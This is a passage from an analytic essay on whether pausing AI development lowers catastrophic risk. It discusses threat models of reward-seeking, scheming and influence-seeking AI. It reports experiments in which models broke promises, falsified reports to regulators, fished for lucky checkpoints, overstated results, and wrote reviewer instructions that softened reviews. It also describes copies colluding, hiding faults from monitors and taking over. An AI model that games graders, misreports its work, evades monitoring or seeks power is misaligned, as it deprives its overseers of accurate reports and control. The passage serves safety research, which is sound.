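One reader thought this was contradictory, because if the first attacker can win and then stop everyone else, a pivotal act must be feasible, and a well-meaning group could carry one out. Herd replied that a pivotal act might be feasible but so bloody that decent people would put it off. After the discussion, Herd thought that the first groups to control such systems would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, and hoped they would declare a global moratorium and share the benefits widely.

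A pause therefore satisfies premise 4 only if it becomes effectively permanent, or if people use it to create one of the lasting conditions on Barten's list.

### The point of no return

People might also lose the chance to prevent a catastrophe well before one happens. Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) that the date to worry about is the day people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it much. This could be years before AI systems control anything.

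Kokotajlo gave three hypothetical examples. In the first, a laboratory has a superhuman AI safely confined but no idea how to align it, while its rivals are about to build and release their own and there is no time left to convince them of the danger. In the second, fairly weak systems are making so much money throughout the economy that slowing development is politically impossible, even though safety is falling behind. In the third, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, and it has made public debate so tribal that no government or developer will take the risk seriously.

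These examples cast doubt on premise 1, the claim that weak systems' failures do little lasting harm. Only the first example involves a superhuman system. In the other two, weak AI does lasting harm by taking away people's ability to respond, and the profitable systems might do this without malfunctioning. If losing that ability counts as irreversible harm, day F in the five-premise argument could come much earlier than the capabilities of today's systems suggest.

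Kokotajlo added that people might lose their influence gradually, over several years, and that this might already have begun. One critic thought the gradual loss deserved more than a closing remark, because any single "point" of no return simplifies it. If the loss is gradual, each year of delay may make a pause somewhat harder to achieve, so it would be unwise to wait for a clear final warning.

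### How close is the window?

The sweet spot and the peak both depend on how soon AI can do AI research. If there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, the sweet spot could pass before anyone used it. In 2026, the two leading American developers began publishing figures on how much AI research their systems do.

In September, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the increase is more reliable than the exact number.

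The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A November post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), shows that progress is uneven. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but failed about 75% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

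Other measures have been rising too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* covers an internal experiment on whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult moments in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The length of tasks AI can complete had been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. At that pace, systems might handle week-long tasks in 2027.

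None of this means that research itself is moving several times faster. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that Claude wrote a large majority of the code going into its products, but the company did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Thomas Kwa of METR has offered an explanation for such gaps. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half deciding what to try and interpreting the results, AI that wrote all the code instantly would at most double the research they get through. Faster coding lets people test more ideas, but they may find good ones about as often as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions behind this model.

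Outsiders can't easily check the companies' figures. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. If that happened, the sweet spot could shrink while people were still waiting for full automation.

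METR later examined Anthropic with much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

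Forecasters who have seen the same public trends still disagree by a decade. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, and AI's fast progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

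Patel's forecast implies that the sweet spot would open around 2028 and might close by 2030, which leaves very little time to negotiate a pause. Erdil's median gives governments more than ten years, but Erdil's 20% is still a large chance of being caught unprepared.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly it affects the world. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates the delay between AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that actually does half of them, giving a 25% chance that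 it is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten.

Slow adoption would give governments more time to respond to AI in hospitals, banks and armies. It would protect less against a danger that begins inside an AI laboratory, because laboratories adopt their own models almost at once. Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% took six months. Slow adoption could even prolong the critical risk period, since power companies and hospitals would presumably be just as slow to install the defences that are supposed to end it.

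Anthropic is unsure what full self-improvement would bring. The Decoder reports that in the company's most extreme scenario, only computing power limits the pace. In that scenario, rare cases of misalignment could compound, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Anthropic said that the world would benefit from being able to slow development down or halt it for a while.

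### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows what a pause can and can't do about a danger that rises over time. All the numbers in it are invented. The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet, and "catastrophe" here should include passing the point of no return. If the hazard in a year is *h*, the chance of getting through that year is roughly exp(−*h*). To get through several years, people have to survive each one, so the yearly chances multiply and the hazards in the exponent add up:

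chance of catastrophe = 1 − exp(−sum of yearly hazards)

Suppose the critical risk period lasts five years, with annual hazards of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, and the danger then ends. The hazards add up to 15.5%, which gives a chance of catastrophe of about 14%.

Suppose governments pause development for ten years after the second year. The pause has its own hazard, because existing systems are still running and somebody may be cheating on the agreement. When development resumes, the world still has to go through the last three years, but the hazards in those years might be half as large if researchers have used the pause to repair some of the faults.

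| Scenario | Sum of hazards | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 15.5% | about 14% |
| Ten-year pause at 1% a year, later hazards halved | 18.5% | about 17% |
| Ten-year pause at 0.1% a year, later hazards halved | 9.5% | about 9% |
| Ten-year pause at 0.1% a year, no repair | 16.5% | about 15% |

The ten-year pause at 1% a year increases the total risk, because it adds 10 percentage points, while halving the later danger removes only 7. With these numbers, a ten-year pause reduces the total risk only if its hazard stays below 0.7% a year.

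A pause without repair can't lower the total risk, however safe the pause is, because the world still faces all the original hazards afterwards. It would look like a success for a long time, though. When the very safe pause ends in year twelve, the accumulated risk is only about 2.5%, compared with 14% without a pause. Nearly all the remaining risk falls in the next three years.

The speed of the repair also matters. If researchers could achieve the same halving in four years, a four-year pause at 1% a year would bring the total down to about 12%, and the other six years would only add risk. Nick Bostrom has modelled this timing in more detail. The example also assumes that the hazard stays constant during a pause, but it would rise if the systems that people kept running became less trustworthy with use.

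## Does apparently good behaviour last?

The hazard during a pause depends on whether the AI systems still in use keep behaving well for long enough, as premise 3 assumes. Their behaviour might decay because they become more capable, because developers keep training them, or because they have been in use for a long time. A pause stops systems from becoming more capable and can stop the training, but people can keep using the systems they already have, so a longer pause means longer use.

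### Why fitness-seekers are safer for a while

Mallen gives some of the best reasons to expect good behaviour to last for a while, but doubts it will last indefinitely. Mallen thinks misalignment in today's models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, which is more tolerable than scheming.

Many fitness-seekers would be easy to satisfy. A high score is only a number in a computer, so developers would give up almost nothing by granting one to a reward-seeking system. A homeowner could similarly promise the house sitter a five-star review in advance, provided nothing in the house looks wrong, but that would not be enough for a sitter who was after the contents of the safe.

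Copies of a fitness-seeker also don't share a goal. If each cares only about the reward for its own task, it gains nothing by protecting another, so developers can use one copy to monitor another. This would be much riskier with a schemer, because all its copies want the same future. In an earlier Redwood Research post, Mallen argues that a reward-seeking monitor would probably report misbehaviour as long as developers could recognise it. Once the misbehaviour is too subtle for developers to recognise, the monitor has no reason to expect a reward for reporting it.

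A fitness-seeker's faults also tend to show early. Mallen discusses "honest tests", in which developers actually give a model control of its own training inside a sealed container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. In theory a reward-seeker would do so, while a schemer would have good reason to hold back. The test works only if the model believes the developers, and it may not.

The danger also depends on how long a task lasts. A system that is scored after building one piece of test software has no time to take over the world first, but one that treats a whole deployment as a single task has far more time, and everything it does during the deployment serves the same reward. Developers can reduce this risk by assigning smaller tasks, though this makes the work harder to coordinate.

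Mallen concludes that fitness-seekers stay controllable at higher levels of capability than schemers do. This extends the period of safety but doesn't make it permanent, because the systems' motivations and capabilities can both change. Early warnings also help only if somebody acts on them, and Mallen suspects that misbehaviour might worsen so gradually that no incident ever persuades developers to stop.

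### A goal that starts in one copy

One copy of a model might acquire an ambitious long-term goal while working, by chance or because somebody gave it an enormous task. A copy that had covered up a mistake might keep extending the cover-up as the consequences of discovery grew worse. A copy might also notice that nobody was scoring its work any longer, so the reward it had always pursued no longer existed, and start to reconsider what to pursue. Mallen thinks such reflection could go in unpredictable directions.

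The goal could then spread to other copies through shared memory files, chat channels or the code they all work on. Long-term goals spread more easily because almost any of them gives a copy a reason to recruit others, while a wish to score well on today's task does not. A cruder trait has already spread in roughly this way. For a while, xAI's Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X, which Mallen cites as an example of a chance quirk that spread.

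The danger grows mainly with how long the systems are in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one task in ten million leaves a copy with an ambitious goal, and that people give the systems a million tasks a day. This would happen about 37 times a year, or 365 times during a ten-year pause. Whether the goal spreads depends on how many other copies each affected copy persuades to adopt it. As with a disease, an outbreak dies out if the average is below one and grows if it is above one. A pause alone does not change that average, but developers can lower it by limiting communication channels that people can't read, preventing copies from running unmonitored, and checking the systems' alignment throughout their use instead of only at release.

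Mallen expects this to become a serious problem only when systems can reflect on why they act as they do. A pause at a low enough capability level might therefore prevent it altogether, but a pause at the level of top human geniuses, as in Plan A, probably would not.

Mallen considers this the most plausible way for a model in use inside an AI company to directly cause a catastrophic loss of control, though still unlikely at present. Mallen also acknowledges a reasonable counterargument, that if thorough and realistic tests before release find nothing close to the necessary misalignment, there is not much reason to expect it later. But the goal might need to arise only once, and tests can easily miss something that rare.

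Slow drift is harder to catch than a sudden change. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They warn that the goal may shift gradually and change the agent's behaviour only subtly. A monitor that looks for one outrageous act could miss this.

A system that keeps learning while in use may drift towards whatever its users reward. In the mathematical model in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), the system ends up doing a task as often as people reward it, with the remaining error shrinking roughly in inverse proportion to time. This helps if people reward the right things. But if they mostly reward work that looks finished, as Greenblatt suspects today's graders do, years of use would teach the system to produce more such work.

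Agents' behaviour can also get worse while their goals stay the same. Vaid found that agents copy a teammate's cheating, which suggests that tests of a single agent overestimate how well a thousand will behave. A pause would not fix this problem, because it comes from how people organise the agents.

### Loyalty for sale

If developers can satisfy a system with few resources, so can somebody else. A burglar could offer the house sitter a hundred five-star reviews in return for the alarm code. In Mallen's version, the offer might come from a person or another AI system. A copy with ambitious goals could promise the other copies a high reward for helping it take over. They might well believe the promise once a takeover looked feasible, because keeping it would take almost no resources.

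Mallen also raises a stranger possibility, but is quite unsure about it. Without anyone contacting it, the system might reason that whoever ends up in power could later reward the actions that helped them, and it might then try to please the likely winner. It could turn against the developers if it did not expect them to win.

A system must be fairly intelligent to follow this kind of reasoning, so a pause at a low enough level of capability would help. Above that level, the danger grows the longer the system is in use, because outsiders have more chances to make it an offer. A decisive advantage for one group could reduce the number of people able to make offers more than a pause could, although copies of the system could still make offers to one another.

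Developers could try to offer an AI system more than anyone else would. Mallen's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published by Redwood Research, proposes giving a system the things it wants that are easy to provide, for as long as nobody notices it acting dangerously. The system would then gain less by acting against its developers, and might be more willing to reveal what it wants. Mallen regards the idea as speculative. It could make systems less useful or strengthen any ambitious motives they have, and it would not work at every level of capability.

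### What training strengthens

A model that seeks a high score and a model that aims to do what its developers intend behave the same way whenever the grader (the automated process that scores their outputs) rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

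The researchers generated thousands of fake documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. The first copy should be more honest than the second if the model mainly follows its developers, and less honest if it mainly follows the grader. The researchers used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the instructions because a capable model might disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test.

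They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. This run was meant to build capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed that tool to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

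| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards completing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A tester who met the later version while it believed that honesty earned the reward would have found that it nearly always kept its word. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result from a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to regulators. The paper also describes a case in which a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

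Højmark and colleagues first ran the experiment on harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, before they turned to honesty. Those results indicate that the change was specific to the grader. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions favoured the grader's style more when it conflicted with what users, developers or an invented European law called for. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The method also worked on models whose motives the researchers already knew. An open model that Redwood had trained to cheat followed the grader's style by a margin of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

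The experiment used unreleased versions of o3, and safety training might have changed the result. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried a similar experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. So this kind of training can evidently produce a reward-seeker, but it doesn't always.

Other recent work explains why the outcome might differ from one training run to another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows its mathematics from population genetics. Let *π* be the share of a model's attempts that show some behaviour, *g* the average advantage in reward of those attempts over the rest, and *k* a constant that depends on the training recipe. Then the log-odds of the behaviour, meaning the logarithm of *π*/(1 − *π*), change at a rate of about

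2 × *k* × *g* × *π* × (1 − *π*)

The term *π*(1 − *π*) is largest when half of the attempts show the behaviour, and about 25 times smaller when 1% do. A rewarded fault that starts out rare will therefore grow slowly at first and then much faster, so it could look negligible in an early test and be common by the end of training. The report's researchers found that behaviours present before reinforcement learning were a useful guide to the finished model, but their frequency could change greatly during training.

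A fault can spread even if nobody rewards it directly. In the experiments in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), small models earned reward for the quality of their answers. An unrelated trait became more common when it tended to appear in good answers and rarer when it tended to appear in poor ones. A trait that was absent from every possible answer could not spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which van der Weij wrote with colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, provides a more general mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* proposes the more specific hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A trick for fooling one kind of spreadsheet test is reinforced only on spreadsheet tasks, but working out what the grader will reward helps on every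 task. In a toy model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

If real models behave like the toy one, this is a problem for developers, because varied training is a standard remedy for models that learn the wrong lesson. It is less of a problem for supporters of a pause, because these pressures act only during training. But a pause on capability would stop them completely only if it also restricted other training, which would prevent developers from training the faults out.

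### Training away the visible faults

If an honest test reveals a reward-seeker, developers could train the model until it passes, but several motives would lead it to pass. The model might have stopped seeking reward, or it might only have learned not to believe such tests. It might also have become what Mallen calls an influence-seeker, a system that tries to keep its own way of thinking in use, even if that means giving up reward. An influence-seeker has a reason to hide its faults, and it might hide those of other copies too, since discovery could lead developers to withdraw them all. The same training could also produce a schemer.

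The results from o3 make this worry more concrete. If a model's honesty depends on what it believes the grader rewards, punishing a lie may only teach it where honesty is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues point out that training then cannot penalise the underlying motive, because the model behaves just as an aligned one would while it is being graded.

Training drives this kind of decay, and competition makes it worse. Mallen describes developers in a race who must choose between releasing a visibly misaligned model, training harder against the warning signs, and losing the race. Without a race, Mallen thinks it would not be exceptionally hard to avoid this trap, for instance by keeping some high-quality checks out of training so that they remain informative. A pause would therefore give developers more time and also relieve the pressure to train against warning signs. It would not itself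 fix misalignment, though, and developers might keep detecting it in each new model they trained.

Developers might instead try to remove bad examples before a model learns from them. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that this often works surprisingly badly. They studied an early stage of training in which a model imitates answers written by an older model. In Google's Gemini, confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in one highly contrived scenario came largely from that older model. For some small sets of questions, deleting the examples did not remove these behaviours, but having a different model write the answers did. Faults can thus pass to a new model through examples that look harmless. Good behaviour can too, so one well-behaved model could make the next easier to train.

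### When force becomes the reliable option

A system might take power even if its only goal is a high score, because people are unpredictable and might retrain or replace it. Mallen argues that once a system could take control and keep it, doing so might secure its score more reliably than cooperating with people. Copies with different goals could agree to work together.

This danger comes from growing capability, so a pause that begins early enough prevents it for as long as the pause lasts. Mallen isn't sure that systems this powerful would still be fitness-seekers. By then, AI might do so much of the research that developers could design a new system's motives directly instead of shaping them through rewards. If the systems were still fitness-seekers, though, Mallen thinks the risk of a takeover would be high.

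A weaker system might start down the same path by arranging to run without monitoring, just to explore its surroundings. It would then have acted against its developers, and would have to choose between letting them find out eventually and making sure they never could. Mallen worries that long, unmonitored reasoning from that position would tend to end in rebellion.

Good behaviour in ordinary tests is weak evidence that an AI system will keep behaving well. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which a system could successfully go rogue, and argues that its motives must keep it from doing so even then. Developers can't safely test this by giving a system a real chance to seize power, so they have to extrapolate from situations in which an attempt would fail.

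The same difficulty affects predictions from one model to the next. Apollo Research explained in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it was giving tests for scheming a lower priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It now mainly studies how trends in training shape behaviour. A pause would make tests for scheming more valuable again, because there would be no next generation to predict.

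### Can developers make it last?

Better training might produce good behaviour that is harder to undo. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether rewarding good conduct in realistic situations would improve a model's behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI says they wrote conversations that tested traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction under pressure, and added a small amount of this material to a model's reinforcement learning. According to gentic.news, the model improved on 44 of 53 safety benchmarks. Training on health questions reduced cheating in other fields. The model also resisted hostile prompts and later training meant to make it harmful.

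That resistance is more relevant to premise 3 than the benchmark scores are, because a reward-seeker that had worked out what the benchmarks measure could also score well. Mallen also sees promise in telling a model during training that it may cheat, so that one that does is still following instructions and does not learn to defy its developers. One risk is that this draws the model's attention to the idea of protecting its motives from training, which might encourage scheming.

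Audits that continue after release could catch changes that training failed to prevent, but the quality of the auditors is a problem. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to find hidden behaviours that researchers had planted in other models. It learned to fabricate worrying findings when they rewarded it for those, and it stated conclusions it had not established when they rewarded it for correct verdicts. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and when half of the training involved models with no planted behaviour.

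The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely reported a problem in a model that had none. Cheap auditors of this quality would make constant checks practical during a long pause. But Rosu and Wang also cite an earlier finding that the auditing systems companies use largely fail against models deliberately trained to resist them. A system that had learned to hide its motives could be equally hard to audit, and regular audits would then give false reassurance.

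Mallen would also like developers to give models a more stable character, with firm rules against seeking power and a settled attitude towards any remaining wish for reward. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* goes further. If flawed training is going to produce some bad motive anyway, developers could choose a relatively harmless one in advance, much as engineers build a spillway to keep floodwater from going over the dam. The chosen motive would be a wish for reward that developers could easily satisfy and that would not change when the system reflected on it. Mallen admits that this could make cheating more common, or turn a jumble of bad habits into a coherent and more capable fitness-seeker.

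Developers can also reset a model, which employers can't do with staff who go bad. Unless developers keep training the model, the numbers inside it don't change, so they can erase its memory and start a fresh copy exactly as it was at release. Frequent restarts would undo much of the drift that comes from long use, but not anything earlier copies had left in shared code. They would also make the systems less useful, since each fresh copy would have to learn its projects again. They wouldn't remove a motive the model already had at release, because every fresh copy would have it too.

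## Can flawed AI do lasting harm through its work alone?

An AI system could behave steadily throughout a pause, never try to gain power, and still do lasting harm if people relied on its work and the work was bad. Suppose a family asks a house sitter to check their old wiring. The sitter knows little about wiring but wants a good review, and so leaves a tidy report with photographs of the fuse box. The family can't judge wiring either, so they trust the report because it looks thorough, and install an electric sauna that the old wiring may not be able to power safely.

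Flawed AI could do lasting harm through its work alone, because plans to buy time before superintelligence usually rely on AI to do much of the safety research. Under Plan A, for instance, AI systems would help repair alignment before governments allowed superintelligence. If the repair only looked sound, the halt would end on schedule and the danger would resume while people felt safer than before.

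### Work that only looks good

A fitness-seeker tries to do well only in ways that somebody might check. It does good work when the checks are good, but when people have to judge by appearances, it focuses on making the work look good. In a Redwood Research essay on fitness-seekers, Mallen calls the result "Potemkin work", after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. As a fitness-seeker gets better at producing such work, a polished report becomes weaker evidence of sound research.

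Greenblatt's Redwood Research post attributes such habits to training that rewards apparent success, and gives more examples. Greenblatt almost never saw a model volunteer that it might have done a poor job. The models were also reluctant to test a finished program from end to end, preferring narrow tests they could be confident of passing.

In one case, Greenblatt had models write questions that take several steps of reasoning to answer, and the first version gave away one of the intermediate answers in the question. As with the half-finished program, the model mentioned the flaw only when Greenblatt asked about problems. Anyone who used those questions to measure a model's reasoning would have overestimated it.

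Mallen points out that poor work can have other causes. A model may not have had enough feedback on a kind of task to learn to do it well, or it may not be trying. Greenblatt had the impression that models weren't trying on conceptual and writing tasks, where they seemed to be bluffing.

### Why safety research suffers more

Cotton-Barratt pointed out that capabilities are easier to score than safety. Sloppy work is therefore easier to catch in capabilities research, where a worthless idea doesn't raise the score. Mallen thinks AI could speed up capabilities research enormously, even well past the point of full automation, while its work is still too sloppy to speed up safety research much.

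Greenblatt thinks the difference is modest so far but expects it to grow, because companies will first fix the faults that cost them money. They might collect better training examples for capabilities tasks, or direct their research towards whatever they can easily measure. Neither would help much with open questions about safety. General methods for getting models to apply good habits from easy tasks to hard ones would help more, provided the models weren't scheming. Sloppiness also adds risk, because if developers need a more capable model to get the same amount of useful safety work, they take on that model's dangers without the benefit.

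Greenblatt describes five caricatures of where this could lead:

- In Slopolis, even highly capable AI produces poor work that looks good, in fields where checking is hard or experts disagree.
- In Hackistan, AI cheats blatantly and with growing skill. People can often detect the cheating afterwards but can't get rid of it.
- In Schemeria, AI systems clearly have long-term goals of their own, and people may have caught them trying to escape control.
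- In Lurkville, AI systems are scheming but nobody has caught them.
- In Easyland, AI systems aren't scheming and their good behaviour carries over to new tasks.

People in Lurkville would think they were in Easyland. Slopolis should be easier to recognise, though Greenblatt thinks AI companies are biased against recognising it and might struggle to fix it even if they did.

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought the world might be heading for Hackistan. By April 2026, Slopolis seemed more likely to him around the time AI research becomes fully automated. One reason is that models still do much of their reasoning in text that people can read, which makes scheming harder. He expects that to change, probably before full automation, and would then worry much more about Schemeria and Lurkville.

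### What happened when researchers gave AI real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Human graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of AI capability.

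On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a particular problem for anyone who plans to have AI judge AI research.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two top-scoring models in an October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% each. They say that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a human had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that called for judgement. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually managed it on the first try.

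One error from that round would be dangerous in a safety study. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who made the same mistake while testing for dangerous skills might conclude that a model lacked them.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had only 11 tasks, all from a single organisation. The scores also don't measure how often a model recognised that its work was poor.

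Another Epoch experiment found clearer signs of that. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a better way to train models. They compared the results with a human method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's technique did not help. Sol's achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Sol seems to have done this by copying earlier methods.

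Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Their working notes showed that they understood this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both reports also made the methods sound more original than they were. Owen and Bye concluded that a human would have to check all the research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

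This happened in capabilities research, so a clear score does not prevent Potemkin work. The score did make the deception easier to expose, because the researchers could discount the lucky runs and compare the remaining results with a known human result. Someone reading an AI's argument that a future system will stay under control has no such result to compare it with.

### Can AI check the work of AI?

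Greenblatt found that it helped to have a separate copy of a model act as a reviewer. But when models set up their own reviewers, they sometimes wrote instructions that led to gentler reviews. Some reports fooled reviewers that Greenblatt had told to look for exactly the kind of cheating that had occurred. When a reviewer pointed out that part of a task was missing, the model that had done the work might cite a lack of time, although nobody had set a deadline, and reviewers often accepted such excuses.

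Greenblatt eventually found a combination of instructions and reviews that solved roughly 80% of one problem and half of a related one. This took human judgement and close attention to the particular fault. Reviewers also seemed less reliable when a system had already used reviews to steer its work, presumably because the system had in effect been practising on them.

Freelance work provides a broader test of AI reviewers. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real projects such as architectural drawings and animations. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the work. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index was released. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the Center also tried replacing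 the human judges with AI ones. The AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8 by a factor of about two and a half. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could discover the fakery only by opening the 3D model itself.

In the same tests, Fable 5 worked with a second agent that played a demanding client, opening the files and sending work back for correction. The Center thought this turned extra spending into better work. AI reviewers can evidently improve a product while still overrating it. That may be good enough for a logo, since the client will look at it before paying, but nobody can check an argument about how a superintelligence will behave just by looking at it.

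### Handing over to systems that pass the fault on

People may eventually be unable to check safety research at all. Handoff is the point at which they therefore let AI systems do and judge this research, along with strategy. Greenblatt thinks this could come very soon after AI automates most safety research, and sees gaining much more time as the only good alternative at that stage.

Supporters of handoff hope for what Greenblatt calls a "Basin of Good Deference", in which each generation of AI makes the next one better aligned. The first systems could be imperfect, as long as they corrected more alignment flaws than they introduced.

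A toy calculation shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose each serious fault in one generation leads, on average, to *r* faults in the next, and that *s* new ones slip in each time:

faults in the next generation = *r* × faults in this generation + *s*

If the first system has four faults and *s* is 1, then with an *r* of 0.5 the number of faults falls to 3, then 2.5, and settles near 2. With an *r* of 1.2, it rises to 5.8, then about 8, and keeps growing. These numbers are invented, and *r* would not stay constant in practice. Sloppy systems would probably have a high *r*, because finding a successor's faults is open-ended work that is hard to check. They are also the systems whose faults most need correcting. Even when *r* is 0.5, two faults always remain, and they might or might not be fatal.

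A model could pass on its faults to its successor without sabotage, just by doing a poor job and describing it as a good one. Hubinger worried that a misaligned model might also do this deliberately. Greenblatt expects that making wildly superhuman AI safe enough to keep the chance of a takeover below 30%, for example, would take large advances over current methods, and that AI would have to do huge amounts of original research that people could not effectively judge.

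### Research that experiments can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful in the fifth essay of the series on solving alignment. Carlsmith wants people to aim first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an idea from the researcher Jan Leike. An alignment MVP is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. People could still supervise the research and step in when they saw a problem, so it does not require handoff. It should also be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if humans could eventually build the superintelligence alone, they could build the MVP first and then have its help.

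Whether people can succeed depends partly on how well they can evaluate the research, which Carlsmith argues varies with the kind of research. Sometimes there is a number to improve, such as the rate at which a model cheats. Much other alignment research resembles ordinary science. Researchers have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can make predictions and run another experiment. In some fields, they can also use mathematical proofs, and people are fairly good at agreeing on whether a proof is correct. Carlsmith thinks humanity's record in such fields justifies optimism about automating this kind of work.

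Conceptual research is harder to evaluate. It includes developing an overall strategy, working out how a future system might go wrong, and judging whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe. People evaluate this work mainly by thinking and arguing about it, and the long disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest that their record here is much weaker. Alignment researchers also disagree about which work in their field is good.

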